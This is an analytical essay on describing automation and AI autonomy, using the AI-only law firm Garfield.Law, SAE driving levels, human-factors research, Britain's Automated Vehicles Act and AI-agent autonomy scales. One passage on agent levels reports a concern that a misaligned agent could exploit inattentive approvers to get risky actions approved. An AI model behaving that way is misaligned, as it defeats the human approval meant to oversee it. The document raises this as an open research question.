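*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tests whether AI can find errors inserted into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working through each excerpt in about 15 steps, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are correct, was only 55.0%. If both figures cover the same excerpts, about six warnings in ten were false alarms. Every model struggled with the subtle errors. A lawyer using such a checker would have to investigate all the warnings and still look for the errors it missed.

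Software can also make human review easier without replacing it. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats errors as inevitable and focuses on showing the reader which claims the testimony doesn't support and which facts the summary left out.

### Garfield.Law

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, the first law firm it had allowed to provide services purely through AI. The firm recovers unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court.

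The service handles a claim in stages. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* and the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, an August 2025 interview with both founders, describe each one.

| Stage | What the software does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Reads the invoice and any contract, checks the time limit and the £10,000 cap, and looks up whether the debtor is solvent | Confirms what the software has understood |
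| First letter | Drafts a polite reminder (£2) or a formal letter before action (£7.50) that discloses the use of AI | Reviews the facts and approves sending it |
| Debtor's reply | Assesses the debtor's reasons and drafts an answer | Supplies missing information and approves |
| Claim | Sends the claim to the court electronically, and applies for judgment if the debtor does not respond | Approves each action |
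| Defence | Drafts the response and prepares the documents for trial | Corrects the facts and approves |

Young and Long use an expert system, which follows rules written in ordinary code, to decide what the language models may do. Ordinary code also applies the £10,000 cap and the time limit. Young compares the arrangement to putting his years of practice in charge of the AI. Before release, the team tested whether the software classified creditors correctly by having it play the part of creditors, including some with no valid debt.

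The SRA considers case law a high-risk area and does not allow the system to propose it. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) supports this restriction. On the exam's writing task, models including OpenAI's o3 gave false references to precedents 66.9% of the time, against 14.8% for statutes. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but the restriction prevents the system from introducing any false precedents.

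The user checks the facts, which she usually knows better than a lawyer does, and approves each step. Young checks the legal work. At launch he read every document the system generated, and he planned to switch to samples chosen by risk once he was confident in the system's work. The SRA had the firm arrange closer oversight in the early phase, and Young described quarterly meetings with the regulator.

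Named solicitors are responsible for all of Garfield's outputs and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance. Young is its compliance officer and answers to the regulator and the courts. Users of an ordinary legal chatbot bear the consequences of its mistakes, whereas Garfield's clients can complain about a law firm. Responsibility shifted from the user to the firm because a licensed firm accepted it, not because of any claim about the software's autonomy. The SRA states that Garfield "is not autonomous", although a reader of Eliot's paper could place it at his fourth level, "domain autonomous".

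The firm's first reported trial win came in June 2026. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human-resources consultant, claimed £7,000 in unpaid fees from a hospitality business, which counterclaimed. She used Garfield for everything from the letter before claim to four witness statements and the bundle of trial documents, according to Slaughter and May. Shortly before trial, Garfield hired a junior barrister, Dominic Li, to argue the case. After a three-hour hearing with counsel on both sides, the court found for Taquidir and dismissed the counterclaim, according to the Law Gazette.

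News reports differ on how much supervision there was. Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, wrote that no lawyer had overseen the work before trial. According to the SRA, solicitors are answerable for all of the work and monitoring is in place. Both accounts could be nearly right if Young had by then moved to checking only a sample of the work, because a solicitor can be responsible for a document that no solicitor has read. This is ordinary in firms that supervise many junior staff, but clients should know which kind of supervision they are buying.

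When a matter goes outside the firm's scope, a person has to take it on. Li took over for the hearing and had time to prepare. Young expects clients to want human lawyers in higher-value cases. The software can easily recognise a debt over £10,000, but a defence that depends on case law is harder to recognise because the software would have to identify a legal point as important without being allowed to research it.

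### Small claims as an operating domain

Garfield is also the best evidence that law is not wholly unlike driving. Long calls the stages of a debt claim "closed problem spaces". Once the claim is in court, the debtor can pay, stay silent, admit the debt or defend, and each response leads to a known next step. Code can check the amount and the dates. The work has a beginning and an end, and the creditor can usually stop without losing anything. A service limited to such claims is far more like SAE International's driverless lorry, which runs one route in daylight, than like a general legal adviser.

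The comparison is convincing for procedure but weaker for facts. The £10,000 cap limits the damage a mistake can do, but not the difficulty of the dispute. Taquidir's case depended on whether there had been an oral agreement and what its terms were, which no uploaded invoice could settle. The counterclaim also made her a defendant with her own deadline, so stopping was no longer safe.

Undefended claims fit the operating domain best, but they are also where errors are most likely to go unnoticed. Long gives the example of software that mistakes a company number on an invoice for the user's own. If a similar error named the wrong debtor and nobody responded, the court could enter judgment against a company that owed nothing. No opponent would have examined the claim, so the remaining safeguard would be the creditor's approval of the form, and a creditor whose earlier forms had all been correct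 might not check it carefully.

Users had started more than 600 claims by the summer of 2026, and the firm had recovered about £500,000 for them. Young says the firm can track the quality of its results mathematically. Publishing separate error rates for undefended and defended claims would test the operating-domain argument better than a win at trial. Australasian Lawyer's *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first* (2026) reports that Australia has licensed no equivalent firm, and in 2025 the American Arbitration Association's president, Bridget McCormack, knew of no American state ready to approve one.

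## Describing autonomy with more than one number

Garfield's clients check the facts of their claims, its solicitors are responsible for the legal work, and its software handles only debts of up to £10,000. No single level number can represent all of this. Engineers, psychologists, legislators and AI researchers have proposed recording these things separately. Each proposal avoids some of the faults of the SAE levels, but several reintroduce one of them.

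### A level with its conditions

J3016 already contains the simplest fix, the usage specification, which gives a level together with its operational design domain, such as "Level 4 at low speeds in designated city centres". Someone who reads the whole specification is unlikely to rank the airport shuttle above a car that drives itself through mixed traffic in the rain.

The conditions take more work to write than the level. A feature has only one domain, but many variables can define it, and the feature works as designed only when every variable is within its limits. Suppose a vendor designs a contract checker for confidentiality agreements that are in English, governed by English law and no longer than 20 pages. A 15-page confidentiality agreement in English but governed by French law is outside the domain. The vendor has to list all the conditions, and the software has to check them all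 if users are to stop supervising it. SAE International notes that a maker may narrow a domain for business reasons, such as expected revenue, so narrow conditions don't prove that the technology is weak.

Besides reliability, a usage specification leaves out how long the person has to respond and who pays for a failure.

The SAE levels cover only driving, and many machines do other work too. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (Warg, Thorsén and colleagues, 2023) replaces the dynamic driving task with a wider "dynamic operational task", which can include working the boom of a digger. This makes the levels usable on building sites and in mines. But if a digger drives itself from trench to trench while a person works the boom, a single level for the whole job doesn't show which task is automated, so each task needs its own level.

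### Rating four functions separately

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) presents a larger model that includes the ten-step scale Eliot passed over. The model divides a job into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. It rates each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic.

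| System | Gathers information | Analyses it | Decides | Acts | Level on a single scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warning | System | System | Driver | Driver | SAE 0 |
| Automatic emergency braking | System | System | System | System | SAE 0 |
| Legal research agent | System | System | Lawyer | Lawyer | Eliot 2 or 3 |

Both emergency systems are at SAE Level 0, yet one brakes the car and the other only sounds a warning. The four ratings distinguish them. The ratings would also reduce the disagreement between the two readers of Eliot about the legal research agent. Both could agree that the software finds and analyses the cases, and the lawyer decides what to argue and files the brief.

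Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as a design method. A designer picks a rating for each function, then considers how it would affect the operator's workload, grasp of the situation, vigilance and skills. If the effects look bad, the designer changes the rating. The designer then considers reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. This is an advantage over the SAE levels, which describe the role a design gives a person but not whether she can perform it.

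This approach requires four ratings instead of one, and they still omit operating conditions and fallback. The table also doesn't specify whether the lawyer must verify the agent's analysis before relying on it, which is the first thing she needs to know.

### The dispute over levels in human-factors research

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended giving up levels altogether. Its task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy".

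The board objected mainly that a level describes a whole vehicle for a whole mission. A mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and people and computers may divide each one differently. A drone might hold its course by itself while a person interprets its pictures, which puts it at two levels at once. The board also found that planners who used the levels as a roadmap concentrated on adding functions to the machine and neglected what the person and machine could do together. It blamed this for brittle designs that needed extra staff whenever conditions changed.

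According to the board, much of the trouble began with a misreading of the early levels written by Thomas Sheridan, a co-author of the four-function model. He meant them as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, but others turned them into steps in a development plan, much as carmakers did with the SAE levels.

The board instead proposed examining a design from three angles: who uses the automation, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander; the phase of the mission; and five trade-offs, such as the one between doing best in expected conditions and coping with unexpected ones. Engineers can use this approach, but the resulting analysis is too long to print on a product, so it can't replace the levels for buyers.

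Several airlines had policies that arranged cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy of levels. But pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, in combinations that fit no single order, so the airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose whichever combination suited the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote this from a 2013 report for American aviation regulators. They also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, where a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful and nobody said yes.

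Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that automation levels predict how people will perform. The main evidence that they do was a 2014 analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments and found that with more automation, people performed better while it worked and worse when it failed. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning took those four and added one of their own, with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved in one experiment, got worse in another and showed no trend in three. Five experiments can't rule out a pattern, but they give designers of professional tools very little to rely on.

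They also list practical questions on which they found no guidance in the research on levels, such as whether one crew member or the whole crew should deal with the automation. The same gap exists in law. The three lawyers behind the Delaware brief could not have used any of these schemes, with one rating or four, to determine which of them was supposed to check the citations.

Kaber (2019) defends levels of automation but argues in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* that they need more detail. Using the SAE levels as his example, he wants each level to describe people's performance, workload and awareness, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, his version of Level 3 gives the driver more to do, including monitoring the road and the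 system. This would make the handover easier, because the driver would already know what was happening. But it would also make Level 3 close to Level 2, and bring back the vigilance problem that Level 3 was supposed to remove.

Endsley, who developed an early set of levels with Kaber, also keeps levels but gives them a smaller role. *Situation awareness and the future of automation* treats the level as one of several choices a designer makes, and the level can differ between functions and change over time. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to be able to take over. No choice of level removes this problem, which is close to the one Bainbridge described for plant operators.

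Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also defends the four-function model he helped develop, and argues that simplifying some parts and elaborating others would address some of Kaber's concerns. Sheridan is less hopeful and expects the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

Most of this dispute is about whether levels help designers predict what people will do. A product label only has to tell users what they must do, so the missing evidence is a strong objection to using a borrowed scale as a design plan and a weaker one to using it as a label. Kaber likewise recommends using levels at the concept stage, to sketch who could do what, and bringing in other methods once there is a detailed design or a prototype to study. Kim and colleagues found that carmakers already work roughly this way.

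Some researchers use diagrams instead. Van Tuijn et al. build on "team design patterns", simple diagrams of how people and machines divide roles and responsibilities. A diagram can show a division that changes during the work, which a number can't. But a law firm would need a diagram for every way of working, and someone would have to keep them current.

### Categories that start from the person's role

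Companies that sell driving systems have mostly wanted fewer categories. Zenseact, a driving-software company, uses only "supervised" and "unsupervised", according to Warg and colleagues. These terms are blunter than the AgeLab's "driving" and "riding", and they put the user's duty in the label.

Mobileye, another supplier, defines four categories by whether the driver's hands must be on the wheel, whether her eyes must be on the road, whether there is a driver at all, and whether the car must be able to reach a safe stop. The useful category is "eyes-off/hands-off", in which the system must bring the car to a stable stop if the driver doesn't resume driving at the edge of its operating domain. It needs her only for problems that arise after the danger has passed, such as a police officer waving the stopped car on. This in effect removes the task that Inagaki and Sheridan thought unreasonable,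 but "eyes-on/hands-off" still requires the other difficult one, watching a system that seldom fails.

Merging categories can also hide important differences. Kim and colleagues describe how MEDIATOR, a European research project, tried to reduce confusion by cutting the levels to manual, assisted and "demonstration" driving. The last group combines SAE Levels 3 and 4, so a person who must respond to a request to intervene has the same label as one who may sleep through it.

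Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines its categories by legal responsibility rather than SAE level. A vehicle can be authorised as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. For some features the Act requires a "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to drive but is not driving. While the feature is on, she cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives, though she keeps other duties, such as having insurance. If the car signals her to take over, she has a set period to do so, after which she is responsible for the driving. A licensed operator oversees journeys that have no user-in-charge. In both cases the Act makes a named company answerable for how the vehicle drives.

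The Act's approval scheme avoids several faults of the SAE levels. A public authority has to approve the vehicle, so the maker no longer grades its own product. The scheme has no ranked levels, so a seller can't claim that a vehicle is almost at the next one. The Act also lets ministers reserve particular words for authorised vehicles. A similar power could have shortened California's long dispute with Tesla over its marketing.

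The user-in-charge still looks a lot like SAE's fallback-ready user. Like the UN and Chinese rules, the Act therefore requires the car to cope safely if she fails to respond. Without that requirement, the Act would have made it an offence to fail at a role that some people can't perform.

Another field can copy the British categories only if someone in that field can grant authorisation. A solicitors' regulator can, but most software that gives legal information to the public has no equivalent authority. If a vendor labelled such software "no user-in-charge", the claim would be as unchecked as "Level 4".

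### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

AI agents, programs that take actions such as searching the web or running code, have a similar scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement. It names each of its five levels after the user's role and illustrates them all with the same model, tools and request for a research report on generative AI.

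| Level | The user is | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An operator | Suggests searches and summarises documents when asked | Runs the whole job |
| 2 | A collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the tasks with the user | Edits anything and takes over at any time |
| 3 | A consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for preferences and advice | Comments, pauses it and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
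| 4 | An approver | Works alone until it is stuck or needs sign-off | Supplies a password, approves or rejects |
| 5 | An observer | Delivers a finished report | Reads the log or switches the agent off |

The software's ability is the same in every row, so the level is its developer's choice. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to act on an intention, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. One that can use many tools but keeps asking for advice has high agency and low autonomy. The distinction matters for risk because an unsupervised agent with only a calculator can do less damage than a supervised one with access to a bank account.

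One proposal is for an independent body, such as a government institute, to issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, with a given model, prompts and tools, in a given environment. The developer would submit evidence of how the agent behaves, and the body would run its own tests. A change to the tools or the environment would require renewing the certificate. The certificate would be a usage specification checked by someone other than the developer, which driving has never had for the SAE levels.

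The suggested test for assigning a level undoes some of this. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent reaches a pass mark, it is Level 5. If not, a user starts approving and rejecting its actions, then gives it advice, and so on, until it passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

Suppose an agent completes 85% of the tasks alone, 92% with a user who approves or rejects its actions, and 97% with one who also advises it. It is Level 5 if the pass mark is 80%, Level 4 if it is 90%, and Level 3 if it is 95%. The agent's design is the same in each case, so the test has measured its capability, which the definition was supposed to leave out. The test can also make an unreliable product seem safer. If an unreliable agent gives its users only a log and an off switch, they are observers by design, but the agent would fail the test without user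 help and the evaluator would then try lower, safer-sounding levels. An evaluator could avoid this by first recording when the agent stops to ask and what it lets the user do, then measuring its success rate separately.

People may also be unable to perform some of the roles on the scale. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will stop paying attention and rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes, and that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, could exploit this to win approval for risky actions. They leave both as open questions. Unlike a passenger in a Level 5 car, who has no duties, the observer of a Level 5 agent holds an emergency switch and can use it in time only by watching a log in which almost nothing goes wrong. Drivers at SAE Level 2 face the same vigilance problem but have more ways to intervene.

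Software companies more often copy the driving levels directly. *The 5 levels of AI agent autonomy* (Podjarny, 2025) matches them one by one to coding tools. Level 1 suggests the next line of code. At Level 2, tools such as Claude Code and Codex write whole features while the developer reviews every change, which Podjarny calls "exhausting". Level 3 agents work alone on code whose tests are thorough enough to catch mistakes. Level 4 covers most software development, and at Level 5 the developer may never see the code.

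Level 3 is the best part of Podjarny's analogy. A good set of tests defines where the agent may work, reveals errors quickly and lets it stop without harm, and driving provides the same three things. The rest of the analogy treats the levels as a sequence of steps. Podjarny praises the driving levels for giving carmakers "clear milestones" and says each level speeds up the next, although SAE International warns against reading the levels this way. Podjarny also founded a company that sells a framework for the detailed specifications that the higher levels are said to require.

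The same product can have very different levels on the two agent scales. A coding agent that works alone for an hour and then asks its user to approve the result is Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the user is an approver. It is Level 2 on Podjarny's if the user has to review every change. Both ratings are correct, but a manager who heard only "Level 4" might well cancel the review.

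*Levels of Autonomy*, by Smakman, Soder and colleagues, uses levels for a different purpose, to help decide who should be liable when an agent causes harm. It proposes a preliminary taxonomy for agents, with the British Act as its case study. The Act is a good model for part of the problem, since it ties a person's responsibility to her role. But it can relieve her of responsibility only because an authority has approved the vehicle and a company has agreed to answer for it. An agent's developer can let it run unsupervised and still disclaim all liability in the terms of use, so the agent's autonomy can't by itself show who should be liable. A court would probably learn more from the last column of the table above than from the first, because blaming a user for failing to take over makes little sense if the agent gave her no way to do so.

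### Garfield on seven lines

Each of these schemes separates some aspects of autonomy and omits others. The checks in the earlier sections suggest seven aspects worth recording separately. The table illustrates them by describing the Garfield service twice, once for a debtor who never responds and once for a debtor who defends the claim and counterclaims.

| | The debtor does not respond | The debtor defends and counterclaims |
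|---|---|---|
| Task | Letters, claim form and application for judgment | Also the response to the defence, witness statements and trial documents |
| Conditions | Debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, within the time limit, with no case law proposed | The same, but the dispute may depend on case law or on disputed facts |
| Measured reliability | No published error rate | No published error rate |
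| Person's duty | The client confirms the facts and approves each step, and solicitors monitor the legal work | The client also corrects the facts and gives evidence, and someone must argue the case |
| Time to act | Usually years before the claim must start | Court deadlines |
| Safe stop | Wait, and send nothing | Waiting may lose the counterclaim |
| Who is liable | The firm and its named solicitors, with insurance | The same |

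A single number would be shorter, but it is unclear which one to use. Eliot's scale could give Level 4, "domain autonomous". Feng and colleagues' scale also gives Level 4, but for a different reason: the client is mostly an approver. Under J3016's logic, the client's role is closer to Level 2 because she has to check the facts at every step, although she has almost no role in the legal questions.

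When the counterclaim arrives, five of the seven lines change, but none of these numbers would. The software is the same as it was the day before, but the client can no longer safely ignore it.

A single number is useful to a creditor who is choosing a service. She can compare two products in seconds, and if one vendor claims Level 2 and the other Level 4 on the same scale, she at least knows that they are promising different things. But she may also conclude that the Level 4 service needs no checking, and let it send a claim with the wrong company number on it. From the seven-line description, she can see how much work is left for her and that the error rate is missing. The firm's totals for claims and money recovered are evidence of demand, so she would have to ask how often its documents were wrong. If one service is better on reliability and another on liability, she has to decide for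 herself which matters more.

Describing autonomy on separate lines is closer to how a regulator works. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's ban on proposing case law is a condition, and the closer early oversight it asked for is someone's duty. It could relax either requirement without deciding that the service had moved up a level. But it has to specify and check each line, and a firm can dispute any of them, so a regulator supervising hundreds of such firms would soon want to sort them into groups.

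Once a case is under way, the creditor has become a client, and she needs the three lines that cover what she has to do, by when, and whether it is safe to wait. She cannot get any of these from a level number. A table she read when she signed up might not help either, because the answers change during the case. On the day the counterclaim arrives, the service would have to tell her what has changed.

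Vendors might use the separate lines as small print. Seven accurate lines under an exaggerated name would work just like the footnotes in Chinese car advertisements. Nobody seems to have tested whether buyers read such a description or act on it.

### What one number is good for

"Level 2" is easier to remember than a seven-line description. The experts in Kim and colleagues' workshop agreed that a shared set of terms helps specialists communicate more efficiently. A car buyer can also use the level to tell a dealer roughly what she wants.

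Single numbers also make systems easy to count. Lee and colleagues could tally America's surgical robots only because they had first sorted them into levels. A seven-line description of each robot would have given a hospital more information, but the researchers could not have tallied the results.

The strongest argument for levels comes from law. The drafters of a rule need a boundary they can cite between the products it covers and those it doesn't. NHTSA's crash-reporting order takes its boundaries from J3016. Without the levels, the agency would have had to write its own definitions and defend them against every company that wanted to fall outside them.

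But this argument supports a boundary more than a scale. NHTSA's stricter reporting rules treat Levels 3, 4 and 5 alike, and the British Act depends mainly on whether anyone has to monitor the vehicle. Lawmakers in another field could likewise base their rules on one of the seven lines, for instance by regulating any legal service whose client is not expected to check the law.

People can remember a number and be wrong about what it means, so ease of memory is a weaker argument for a single number than it seems. Respondents in the AgeLab survey often picked the wrong duties even with SAE's definitions in front of them. A short phrase is about as easy to remember as a number and harder to misread. A vendor could label its product "you check the facts, we check the law" and print the seven lines underneath.
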